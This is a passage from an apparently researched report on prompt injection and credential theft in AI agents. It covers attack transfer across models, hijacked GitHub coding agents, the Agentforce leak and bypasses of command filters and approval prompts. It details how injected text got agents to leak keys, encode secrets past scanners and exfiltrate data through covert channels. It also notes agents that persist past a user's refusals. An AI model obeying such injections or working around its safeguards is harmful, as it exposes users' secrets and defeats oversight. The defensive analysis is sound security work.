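The mix of attacks, by contrast, makes the strong models look safer than they would against an attacker who picked the best attacks available. More than half of the set came from five of the more vulnerable models and only 1.6% from Opus 4.5, and attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones.

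The matrix probably overstates how often an attack would work unchanged on another company's product. Contestants saw each scenario in detail and wrote their attacks for one particular conversation, and the reruns placed the text in exactly the same conversation with another model. An attacker moving from one company's product to another's would usually face different tools, different data and a different harness.

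These problems weaken the case for a common cause but do not remove it. A stronger objection is that the models differ widely in vulnerability. In the reruns, Qwen3 VL was about 20 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5. All 13 models process instructions and data in a single input, so their rates should be similar if that alone determined their vulnerability. Developers can evidently reduce vulnerability a great deal through training.

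More plausibly, the models share a tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear, and developers have suppressed it to very different degrees. The contest supports this, since every model obeyed some injected text, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that one flaw explains the attacks on all of them. Some successful attacks may exploit a mistake that only one model family makes, and those that worked on Qwen3 VL but never on Opus 4.5 are good candidates.

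### Attacks tailored to the target

The reruns don't measure how much an attacker can gain by revising the text for a particular model. In January 2025, CAISI reported that the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best attack that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used in development. The new attacks were developed in a simulated office but also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments. Trying each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate on a group of five harmful tasks from 57% to 80%.

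Published defences were just as sensitive to adaptation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some added instructions or markers to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some used a second model to detect hostile text, and some relied on information hidden from the attacker. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

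Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with methods that propose an attack, observe the result and improve on it. They automated some of these methods and also held a contest with more than 500 participants. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with these methods. The most resistant detector still let through 71% of attacks. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

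The test was severe because the attackers had ample computing power and, in some cases, could see the detector's suspicion score for their text. Several of the 12 defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, so their results provide little evidence about agents, and none of the 12 limited the agent's permissions.

The 12 defences in the study used quite different techniques, yet a few general search methods found attacks on all of them, so a low transfer rate is poor evidence that a model is secure.

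### Newer models in 2026

Gray Swan has held further contests and used them to build new benchmarks that correct some problems with the first rerun. The July 2026 version had 1,130 attacks in 28 new scenarios, and the September version had 1,804 attacks in 37. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on many models, so attacks on a single weak model no longer dominate. But because of this selection, the benchmarks cannot show what share of attacks transfer in general.

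Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 leaves out models that contestants had attacked. Anthropic explains that these models typically do worse on the benchmark because contestants often tailor attacks to them. Contest attacks are therefore partly specific to their targets, as expected if models share some weaknesses but not others.

The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, using figures from the Opus 5 card (July) and the Fable 5.1 card (September).

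| Model | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

Most of the other companies' models in the September test were between 24% and 53%, so the gaps between developers are still large, and no model in the table was at zero. Comparisons across the columns are unreliable because the result for Opus 5 more than doubled when Gray Swan added attacks and Anthropic changed the test conditions. The models may also have had different protection, since the Claude models ran without their special defences against injection, while other companies' models ran as the public gets them, with or without extra safeguards.

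Results differ with a stronger attacker. Shade is an automated tool from Gray Swan that learns to write injections by trial and error. In September, Anthropic reported results for a new version that Gray Swan had trained for longer on 40 coding scenarios and then tested on the same 40. Anthropic considers this test far more generous to the attacker than real conditions. With reasoning on and no extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 90.93% of the time against Opus 5 and 19.47% against Sonnet 5. Detectors that check tool results for injections lowered the rates to 18.21% and 15.76%.

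Opus 5 was the more robust of the two models in July's benchmark but much the weaker against the new Shade. OpenAI's models show a similar reversal. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), but in Gray Swan's benchmark Luna was more than twice as vulnerable as Sol. The tests used different attacks and scenarios, and the gap in OpenAI's results is small. Still, reversals like these would be surprising if models differed only in overall robustness. They suggest that each model resists some kinds of attack better than others.

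Tests of Fable 5.1 provide unusually direct evidence on transfer between related models. When a filter for dangerous cyber or biological content is triggered, the product passes the request to an older Claude model. Anthropic made 1,100 attempts against the product in a browser, using attacks that testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8, the next model in that line, handled about 121 attempts and followed the injected instructions in 20, or roughly 17%. Fable 5.1 itself handled about 924 and followed them in 8, or just under 1%. The two groups are not strictly comparable because the filter determines which requests go to the older model, but the difference is large and consistent with the 2025 finding that attacks transfer best within a family.

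A product built on a new model can also keep the previous model's vulnerabilities if it still sends some requests to that older model. In the test with the stronger Shade, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

It is less clear whether attacks that work on robust models still work widely on weaker ones. Neither system card breaks down its results by the model each attack first succeeded against, so the evidence for the asymmetry in the contest's matrix is still limited to models from late 2025.

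## Agents that hold credentials while reading untrusted text

Every model in the contests followed some injected instructions, so the harm from a hijacked agent depends largely on what it can access. An assistant that can only read mail and write a plain-text summary cannot send the messages to an attacker. If it can also open web pages, an injected email could make it send them to an attacker's website.

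### The lethal trifecta

An agent is dangerous when it has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out, a combination Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In *The Summer of Johann* (2025), Willison warns that anyone who gives a model both secrets and untrusted text has to be very confident that the secrets can't leak. That is difficult because data can leave in so many ways. For example, if a chat window loads an image from a web address, the address can contain stolen data, which the attacker's server records when the request arrives. If the agent can post public comments, the attacker can read the stolen data there without running a server.

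Credentials are an especially damaging kind of private data to leak, because a thief can keep using them without the agent's help until they expire or their owner cancels them.

Removing any one of the three elements prevents the theft even if the model obeys the attacker. But each element usually serves a purpose. A mail assistant, for example, has to read outsiders' mail, so its developer can only restrict what else it can see or where it can send data.

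The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent can do harm without leaking anything. Microsoft (2026) therefore recommends a broader version called the Agents Rule of Two, under which no automated workflow should combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Microsoft illustrates the danger of changes with a real case in which someone opened an issue in a copy of a large documentation project, where an AI bot could read files and propose edits. The text was disguised as a feature request, and the bot responded by proposing an edit that added hidden code to a page. If a maintainer had accepted the edit, the code would have stolen the login sessions of visitors to the site. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to find out which injections worked.

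### Devin, OpenHands and the summer of 2025

Willison's essay is about a series by the researcher Johann Rehberger, who published a report on a flaw in an AI product every day in August 2025. By mid-August, Rehberger had covered products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub and several smaller companies.

Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, works unattended in the cloud. Rehberger spent $500 testing it and found no protection against injected text that told it to run commands. A hijacked Devin could leak secrets through its browser, its command line or images. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had the same problems, and Rehberger showed that injected text could make it leak access tokens.

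OpenHands was previously called OpenDevin, so its developers clearly had Devin in mind. They had to write their own code because Cognition doesn't publish Devin's, so this weakness recurred rather than being copied.

The agents differed most in how injected text could get data out or loosen their restrictions. ChatGPT would load images from a domain where anyone can rent storage, and Claude Code ran some network commands that could carry data out without asking the user. In Amp and GitHub Copilot, injected text could make the agent edit its own settings to give itself more freedom.

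Many companies had not fixed the flaws 90 or 120 days after Rehberger reported them. Willison suspects that most of these fixes would have made the products much less useful. Because Rehberger chose the products and published the failures, the series cannot establish what share of agents had the problem, but it does show that the combination was common in well-known products months before the better-known GitHub cases.

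### Comment and Control

Outsiders can usually open an issue or a pull request on a public GitHub repository, where a software project is stored. An issue is a bug report or request, and a pull request proposes a change to the code. GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, can respond to either by starting a job on a temporary machine called a runner. A job that uses an AI agent normally needs a key for the model and a token for working on the repository. The agent therefore has secrets, reads strangers' text and can publish its output on GitHub.

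This was true of all three GitHub agents that Aonan Guan hijacked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, as Guan details in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). The name is a play on "command and control", the channel hackers use to direct machines they have taken over. Here the channel is GitHub itself, so the attacker needs no outside server.

Guan started with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. The tool inserted each pull request's title into the model's prompt and let the model run commands on a machine where all the job's credentials were available. Instructions in the title made the agent publish an Anthropic key and a GitHub token in its review. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which works on issues, similarly posted its own Google key in a public comment.

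GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because it had three additional defences, but the researchers got past all of them:

- A filter removed credentials from the process that ran the agent's commands. Other processes on the same machine still had them, and the agent could inspect those processes.
- A scanner searched the agent's changes for text that looked like a credential. The agent had encoded the credentials, so the scanner did not recognise them.
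- A firewall blocked most internet addresses but had to allow GitHub, because that is where the agent delivers its work. The credentials left by the same route.

The attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents needed no action from the victim, since an attacker can start the job by opening a pull request or an issue. With Copilot, a maintainer had to assign the issue to the agent, but GitHub's normal page view hid the malicious instructions.

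Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. It blocked one command and told users to run the tool only on pull requests they trust (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). This is a large restriction for a security review tool, because code from strangers most needs review. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings, but the agent kept the same tools, according to SecurityWeek. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that its filter was meant to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further.

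Guan calls the cause architectural because the agent processes outsiders' text in the same environment that holds powerful tools and secrets. The attack works through titles and comments that the agent is supposed to read, so it doesn't depend on a parsing error that a programmer could correct. Guan argues that the agent's need for secrets conflicts directly with its need to read untrusted input.

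Given this argument, blocking one command or adding a warning was unlikely to be enough. But the conflict is less complete than Guan suggests, because the harness needs the key to call the model, while the commands that the model chooses to run usually don't need it. Guan's own advice relies on this kind of distinction. A code reviewer that doesn't need a command line should not get one, and an agent that summarises issues doesn't need a token that can change the repository. Fixing the problem requires changes to the system's architecture, which developers can often make.

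### Novee's attacks on the companies' own repositories

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also use their coding agents on their own GitHub repositories. Elad Meged of the security company Novee attacked the agents there while they ran with default settings, so the companies could not blame a customer's configuration. Meged disclosed the findings in late July 2026 and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat conference in August (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*).

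*Elad Meged (Novee Security)* (2026), notes on the talk, describes three successive attacks on Claude Code over about three months. The first used a version-control command that Anthropic had approved in advance and protected with 23 checks. Anthropic responded by removing most command-line access. Meged then found that the agent could still read files outside the project's folder, including one with the job's secrets. Anthropic initially considered this outside its threat model, but after Meged got secrets out through a report that the job published, Anthropic blocked that route.

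The agent could still read the secrets, so Meged looked for another way to send them out. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages could access about 98 sites without asking for permission, and one of these publishes download counts. Meged could signal a secret through the counts by making the agent fetch particular files. Few people would think of a download counter as a way to send data, which is a good reason to keep secrets out of the agent's reach instead of trying to find every way they could leak. Anthropic patched this too.

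Google's agent read every new issue in the Gemini CLI repository and ran with automatic approval for its tools. Meged obtained credentials that allowed changes to the project's code, which an attacker could have used to reach the many people who install software from that repository. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs without a person present. The change was large enough to break some existing setups.

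OpenAI split its issue-labeling workflow into two Codex runs that shared a folder. The first run read an outsider's issue and classified it, ordinary code checked the classification, and the second run used a GitHub token to apply the label. The first run could leave a file in the shared folder that Codex treats as instructions, and the second would load it. The check did not catch this because it examined only the classification. OpenAI separated the two runs into different jobs with their own copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and added the instruction file to its list of protected files.

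A company can keep the trifecta out of each agent and still have it in the whole workflow. Anything that passes from the agent that reads outside text to the agent with the credentials can carry an injection, including files that nobody meant to pass on.

### How specific is the common mistake?

Witts reports Meged's explanation that in all three products, one part marks something as safe and a later part acts on it with more authority than the original decision allowed for. Meged advises engineers to list everything a product labels "read-only", "restricted" or "pre-approved" and find out which component relies on each label.

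This description is useful for auditing, but it is broad. It covers an approved command, incomplete separation between processes, and a shared folder, and an engineer who fixed one of these would not know how to fix the others. In CWE's terms, it is probably more abstract than the "base" level.

Copilot, Gemini CLI and Claude Code Action shared a narrower mistake, which was to withhold credentials from the commands they ran but leave them in other processes that the agent could read. GitHub removed credentials from the process that ran Copilot's commands, but the agent could inspect other processes that still held them. Google gave Gemini CLI's commands a cleaned copy of the environment, but Meged found that they could read the original from the parent process. Microsoft found that Claude Code Action ran commands in a sandbox without the credentials, but its file-reading tool ran outside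 the sandbox and could read the main process's Anthropic key. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the relevant system files within a week.

All three companies had recognised the danger and blocked the most obvious route to the secrets, but had left them on a machine where the agent could read them another way. Because the products have separate harnesses and needed separate fixes, this is good evidence of a recurring weakness. The weakness is also specific enough for an engineer at a fourth company to check for it in an afternoon.

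### How independent are the coding cases?

Six attacks succeeded across "Comment and Control" and Novee's work, but they involved only four companies because Anthropic and Google appear in both. Microsoft found another flaw in an Anthropic product. Guan and Meged also chose prominent products and looked for a pattern they already suspected, so their results provide little evidence of how common the weakness is among agents in general.

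All of these agents ran on GitHub Actions, which delivered the outsider's text, started the job, put credentials on the runner and provided a public place for the output. A critic could reasonably argue that the researchers found the same dangerous environment several times.

By default, GitHub gives no secrets to a job triggered by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the repository. However, OODA Loop reports that most AI agent integrations use a different trigger that provides secrets, because the agent needs them to work. Attackers can also use comments, which the default protection does not cover. The exposure comes partly from how companies and maintainers set up agents on GitHub, and less from a defect in the platform.

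Default settings spread each company's choice to its customers. GMO Flatt Security explains that Claude Code's GitHub action uses the token belonging to Anthropic's GitHub app unless the developer supplies another, which simplifies setup. Projects that keep this default all reflect the same decision, so they should not count as separate evidence that the weakness recurs.

Similar attacks work outside GitHub Actions, which is the best reason to think that GitHub Actions is not the cause. Devin and OpenHands do not depend on it, and a case from September 2026 did not involve coding.

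Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with sales and customer records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Zenity called SalesBleed. Many companies have a web form for sales enquiries, and Salesforce turns each submission into a record. Zenity submitted instructions through such a form. When an agent later processed the record as part of its normal work, it looked up other customers' company names and deal sizes and sent them out. The attacker needed no Salesforce account, and nobody at the victim company had to click anything.

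Zenity's method bypassed a Salesforce control that was supposed to remove untrusted links from the agent's output. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce fixed the control on 18 August. As in Claude Code's published report, the fix blocked a way for data to get out. Agentforce still has to read enquiries from strangers and look up customer records, and Zenity warns that any agent with "the same three ingredients" may be open to a similar attack.

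Agentforce and the coding agents had different makers, tasks and platforms, so the combination of holding credentials and reading untrusted text clearly recurs. All the evidence for the narrower mistake of hiding secrets from only one process comes from coding agents on GitHub Actions. Other platforms may separate processes differently, so the mistake may not be equally common there.

### Leaks without prompt injection

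Agents can also expose secrets when nobody is attacking the model. The security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in Claude Code's local settings files in public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). The feature saves what a user has approved in a file, sometimes with a secret included, and developers had published these files along with their code. Apiiro found another 1,160 secrets in places such as older versions of files and saved conversations with agents.

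In another case, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, a coding assistant could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed working passwords. No hostile instructions were involved, so a filter for them would not have helped.

The largest case often linked to AI agents was also a conventional theft. Drift, a chat assistant from the company Salesloft, talks to visitors on business websites and can connect to the business's Salesforce account. Between March and June 2025, attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens customers had granted Drift. In August they used the tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. Google's threat researchers reported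 that the attackers then searched the data for more credentials.

The attackers used the tokens directly and did not need to trick Drift's model, so a model that never obeyed injected text would not have stopped them. The damage was widespread because one company held working tokens for hundreds of others, and many of those tokens gave access to large amounts of data. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, after the attackers had been using them for more than a week.

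The distinction is less clear when an agent finds a badly stored secret and an attacker then gets the agent to reveal it. Okta's *Phishing the agent* describes tests of OpenClaw agents on several models, using prompt injection and other manipulation. Some agents revealed secrets that were in their prompts or configuration files. Okta sells access-management products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the result is plausible. Someone had to leave the secrets in those places before an injection could expose them. Investigators should record both the poor storage and the agent's disclosure, since fixing only the agent would leave the secret where another program could find it.

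### What better credentials can and cannot prevent

Giving a credential a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. A token that expires after ten minutes is useless to someone who finds it in an old log, but an attacker waiting for it can use it immediately. A hijacked agent can also do damage while its token is still valid. If thieves can steal whatever the program uses to renew its tokens, the short lifetime may offer no protection.

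To limit what a credential can do, Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with only the permissions that workflow needs. It also recommends alerts for unusual key use. Separate keys make it easier to cancel one without stopping everything else. Aikido Security suggests restricting GitHub tokens to known network addresses. This would stop a thief from using a stolen token on another computer, but it would not stop the agent from misusing the token on its usual computer.

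The more thorough approach is to keep the credential away from the agent altogether. A separate service holds the credential. The agent sends its request without one, and the service checks the request, adds the credential and passes it on. An injection then can't reveal the credential, because it isn't on the agent's machine. This works only if the agent can't reach the credential some other way. GitHub, Google and Anthropic all removed secrets from one process but still left them within reach.

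Even perfect separation of the key from the agent leaves the confused-deputy problem, because the service that holds the key adds it to whatever the agent requests, including a request to forward a message that an attacker wants sent. The service can block some requests, such as any attempt to write to a new address, but it may be unable to distinguish a malicious request from one the user wanted.

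The table applies each measure to the cases above.

| Case | Short-lived credential | Narrower permissions | Credential kept out of the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control | Limits later use of stolen tokens | Limits what stolen tokens can do | Prevents theft of the credential |
| Documentation bot described by Microsoft | No help | Helps only if the bot can no longer propose edits | No help |
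| Agentforce | No help | Reduces the number of records exposed | No help |
| Salesloft Drift | Helps if the thief cannot renew the token | Reduces the data exposed for each customer | No help, because the thieves took the tokens from Drift's own systems |

Narrower permissions are the only measure in the table that could help in all four cases, but they are also the most likely to interfere with the agent's work. A sales agent is of little use if it cannot look up customers, but its developer could let it see only the record it is working on and require a separate request for anything else. An injection in that record could then expose one customer's details instead of the whole database.

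## Command filters, user approval and isolation

Permissions are harder to narrow for an agent that runs commands. A sales agent can do its work with one customer's record, but a coding agent has to build programs, run tests and install software. Its developer cannot predict every command it will need, so most coding agents pass commands to the shell, the program that carries out typed instructions on a computer. Unless something limits them, these commands run with all of the user's permissions.

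Separate teams have tried to make the commands agents run safe in the same three ways: checking each command against a list, asking the user to approve it, or trusting hosting that already runs other software securely. All three can work for ordinary programs, but they depend on assumptions that don't hold for agents.

### IBM Research's two penetration tests

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research carried out two penetration tests (authorized attacks to find weaknesses) on proprietary agent products that they do not name. It was unclear at the time whether stricter coding standards and formal reviews had kept such products free of the flaws already known from open-source agents.

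The first product was an assistant for fixing bugs reported on GitHub. A developer adds a tag to an issue, and one or more agents read the issue, its comments and a copy of the code to locate the bug. If the developer has switched on editing, other agents write a fix, which the assistant posts for review. The testers had the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy of the assistant to attack. They thought this access only saved time, because an attacker could have learned much the same by using the assistant.

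Anyone who could open an issue could attack the assistant if the repository's owner then tagged the issue. When an issue's description of a bug conflicted with the code, the assistant often accepted the description, so a made-up error report could lead it to propose a harmful fix. It also posted detailed comments when an injection failed, which let attackers test and refine their injections on their own repositories. In the most serious attack, the testers used the assistant's command tool to take control of its container, the isolated environment it ran in. From there they could reach an outside server and storage that held copies of other repositories registered with the assistant.

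The second product let customers of an AI service build their own chat agents, and the testers had the same access as an ordinary customer. Two of the tools ran Python code in a container on the provider's servers. Using one of them, the testers asked an agent for code that would give them control of the container, and the model ran the code even though it had identified it as potentially unsafe. The other tool had a debugging screen that ran a customer's code without involving the model, so a better-trained model would not have prevented this. The container held security certificates, details of internal services and data from earlier runs, which could have exposed one customer's work to another.

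Afterwards, the testers asked the developers what safeguards they had used. The GitHub assistant's team had relied on all three common approaches.

### Lists of permitted and forbidden commands

A command list relies on software to judge from a command's text what it will do. The assistant's developers had permitted the commands that came up most often in benchmark tests, except those they considered dangerous, and banned some options of the rest. But frequent use in benchmarks shows that a command is useful, not that it is harmless. Several permitted commands had little-known features for starting other programs, which the testers could use to run anything they liked.

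Checking commands against a list can work for a program that issues a few commands in forms its programmers chose, but an agent constantly composes new ones, and hostile text can influence every part of them. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) points out that blocking all options would make the commands useless, while blocking only the dangerous ones requires a full understanding of hundreds of options. The shell also rewrites a command before running it, so it may run something different from what the filter approved.

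Anthropic made a similar mistake in Claude Code. The product combined a list of approved read-only commands with a list of forbidden patterns, and Flatt Security's *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* describes eight ways a researcher got past both. Anthropic has fixed these flaws. Meged's first attack on Claude Code got past a similar set of checks.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, examined eight widely used coding agents, which they kept anonymous while the makers worked on fixes. Four could miss an extra command hidden in an approved line, and two did not check for one. The other two asked the user about any line with special characters, which is safer but means more questions. The researchers could make five of the eight agents run any command the researchers chose, without the user's approval, by combining flaws in filters, approval and file access.

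The broadest survey of such filters is Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published in June 2026. The company found a way past the filter in Hermes, an open-source agent, then examined ten other popular open-source agents. It reports that ten of the eleven left the route to the shell open to attack, but only five of those ten had a filter to evade.

| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that searches the command's text for patterns | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Nearly all test cases got through (16 of 16 for opencode, 22 of 23 for Goose) |
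| Filter that first splits the command into parts | Cline (optional), Roo-Code | A few got through (2 of 13 and 4 of 18) |
| The user's approval, with no filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once approval is automatic |
| Container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protects the user's computer until someone switches to the documented local mode |
| Filter that interprets the command more fully | Continue | None of 21 cases ran without permission |

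The last five of the ten failed because users could switch the protection off. This is a different problem from a filter that fails while it is on, though it is a fair criticism of products whose users often switch the protection off.

The attacks also had two preconditions. First, the model had to produce the harmful command. In Adversa AI's live tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when the request was blunt but complied when it looked like a routine part of the project. Second, the agent had to be running commands either without asking for approval or outside its container. Both settings are common in automated jobs where nobody is present to answer questions.

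The command filter in Continue splits a command into parts as the shell would and also checks any commands nested inside it. If it can't determine what will run, it prompts the user for approval, and it blocks a short list of destructive commands regardless of the user's settings. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could build something similar in two days. The filter still has gaps, and it prompts the user about many harmless commands.

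Continue's unattended mode skips those questions. In that mode, 18 of 24 test attacks ran or would have run, and only the six on the refusal list failed. Even the best filter in the survey therefore depended largely on the user reading the questions and answering them well.

### A user's approval

Approval protects a user who knows what the agent is about to do and pays attention. The GitHub assistant's developers told the testers that a user who tags an issue consents to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But Eykholt and colleagues could hide instructions in an issue so that the assistant received them but GitHub's normal page did not show them. The owner could therefore tag the issue without having seen the instructions the agent received.

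Approval requests can mislead in the same way. Wiz's *GhostApproval* (July 2026) reports a test of six coding assistants with a symbolic link, a file that redirects any program that opens it to another file. Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity asked permission to edit a seemingly harmless project file, but the edit would change a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. The real target appeared in Claude Code's reasoning but not in its question to the user. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before offering to undo the change, and Augment did not ask for approval.

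Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. Augment and Windsurf's maker acknowledged the reports but had announced no fix when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report, saying the user had chosen to trust the folder and had then approved the edit. It later said it had added a warning about such links nine days before the report arrived. Wiz lists a later version as affected, which conflicts with Anthropic's account.

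Lee and colleagues had already found in 2025 that nearly all of the agents they tested mishandled symbolic links. Each maker in Wiz's test had to fix its product separately, and the products asked for approval in different ways. This is strong evidence that the weakness recurs, and the weakness is specific enough for engineers elsewhere to test for.

An accurate approval request does not help if the user has stopped reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code and one request in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after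 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most of these questions with an automated reviewer. But other evidence supports the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of agents and file systems, found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not give enough information to judge (some reports are counted in both groups).

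*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with user approval switched off, so the agents could run commands without asking. Its test, AIShellJack, placed 314 hostile instructions in coding-rule files, which developers often download to tell an agent how to write code. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the product, the model and the project. With the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate was 69.1% in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot.

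These rates were measured on 2025 products under conditions that favoured the attacker. Coding-rule files exist to give an agent instructions, so obeying one is less of a mistake than obeying an email. The attacks also depended heavily on their wording. When Liu and colleagues removed the heading that called the hostile task mandatory, almost none of 20 sample attacks worked.

Another of their results is likely to hold for longer. They told Cursor to write the hostile commands into the project's code instead of typing them into the terminal, and the code contained them in 277 of 314 tests (88%). A developer who later ran the project would also run the attack. Command filters and approval requests at the terminal don't cover this.

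### Automated reviewers

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with a second model that checks the agent's riskier actions. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so hostile text in a web page cannot reach it directly. In one of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested, the same model proposed a command and declared whether it needed approval, so one injection could control both.

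In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In March, it caught 83% of 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

The automated reviewer's value against prompt injection is harder to establish. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no injection succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer and its related safeguards on. But only 0.09% succeeded with them off, so there was little room for improvement. Apollo Research wrote synthetic attacks to defeat the reviewer, and 12% got past it at first, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Even so, an automated reviewer is probably better than a person who approves everything.

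### Hosting built for ordinary software

The GitHub assistant's developers assumed that their cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it already hosted other applications. An ordinary application does what its programmers wrote, so its operators can learn what normal activity looks like, which is harder with an agent that writes and runs new code in response to text from strangers. The monitoring systems raised no alarm during the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. Eykholt and colleagues also found that logs did not always record the agent's reasoning and actions, which would have made a real attack hard to reconstruct.

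The team behind the agent-building platform left security restrictions to customers, expecting them to add these before putting their agents into use. But customers' code ran on the provider's servers from the first experiment, so the provider was exposed before any customer had reason to add a safeguard.

The developers of OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, knew of the danger but did not eliminate it. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed its design and code as they stood in February 2026 and found many protections, including lists of people who may contact the agent, containers for its tools and a scanner for the skill files it loads. But by default the main session ran outside any container with the user's full access, including to OpenClaw's own program and settings. In theory, an injected instruction could have made the agent switch off its protections. Eykholt and colleagues attribute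 this to the agent's power to act as its user and do not consider it a bug that a patch could fix.

OpenClaw's permission rules were also hard to configure correctly. They applied at four levels, from the whole installation down to single tools, and the order of precedence among levels was complicated. A user could weaken the protection by mistake, and an automatic audit might not detect the mistake because the rules would still be valid.

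### How much the cases prove

Two penetration tests show that formal reviews did not keep these weaknesses out of two proprietary products, but as case studies they cannot show how common the weaknesses are. Adversa AI chose its agents for their popularity, so its results describe well-known open-source tools and not agents in general. As a security company, it also has an interest in alarming results, as Wiz similarly does, and its headline of ten in eleven is more alarming than its own breakdown. But Lee and colleagues, who are academics with nothing to sell, found the same kinds of mistake, and several makers accepted the reports and changed their products.

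Most of these weaknesses probably arose independently, but some may have been copied. The filters differed in design and in how badly they failed, and the makers had no common component to patch. However, proprietary agents often borrow from open-source ones, and Lee and colleagues found the two similar enough in structure that studying open agents helped them understand closed ones. Roo-Code began as a fork of Cline, so the two filters in the table that split commands into parts may not be separate cases.

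### Old mistakes that are easier to reach

A sceptic could object that none of this is particular to AI. Symbolic links have caused trouble for decades, and the tricks in Adversa AI's survey are about thirty years old. MITRE classifies the flaws that Flatt Security found as ordinary command injection in its official record, *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025). Eykholt and colleagues themselves write that many vulnerabilities in agents are not fundamentally new. The objection applies especially to their second test, since any service that runs customers' code in a poorly isolated container has the same problem.

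A common argument is that agents make old flaws easier to exploit. danusminimus's *The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors* describes a way of tampering with a program's settings that earlier researchers could use only with direct access to the machine. In Cursor, an attacker could do it by getting the agent to read hostile text. danusminimus reported the flaw in August 2025. Cursor called it systemic and released a fix in January 2026.

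When a safeguard blocks an agent, the agent often looks for another way to finish its task, whereas an ordinary program that cannot open a file reports an error. One software developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. This persistence makes gaps in a safeguard more likely to matter, even those a person might never notice.

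Engineers can use existing catalogues to predict many of these mistakes because the mistakes are old, but the exposure is new and rules out one of the old remedies. Programmers have long avoided command injection by calling a few fixed functions instead of the shell, but a coding agent needs most of what the shell can do.

### Isolation measures

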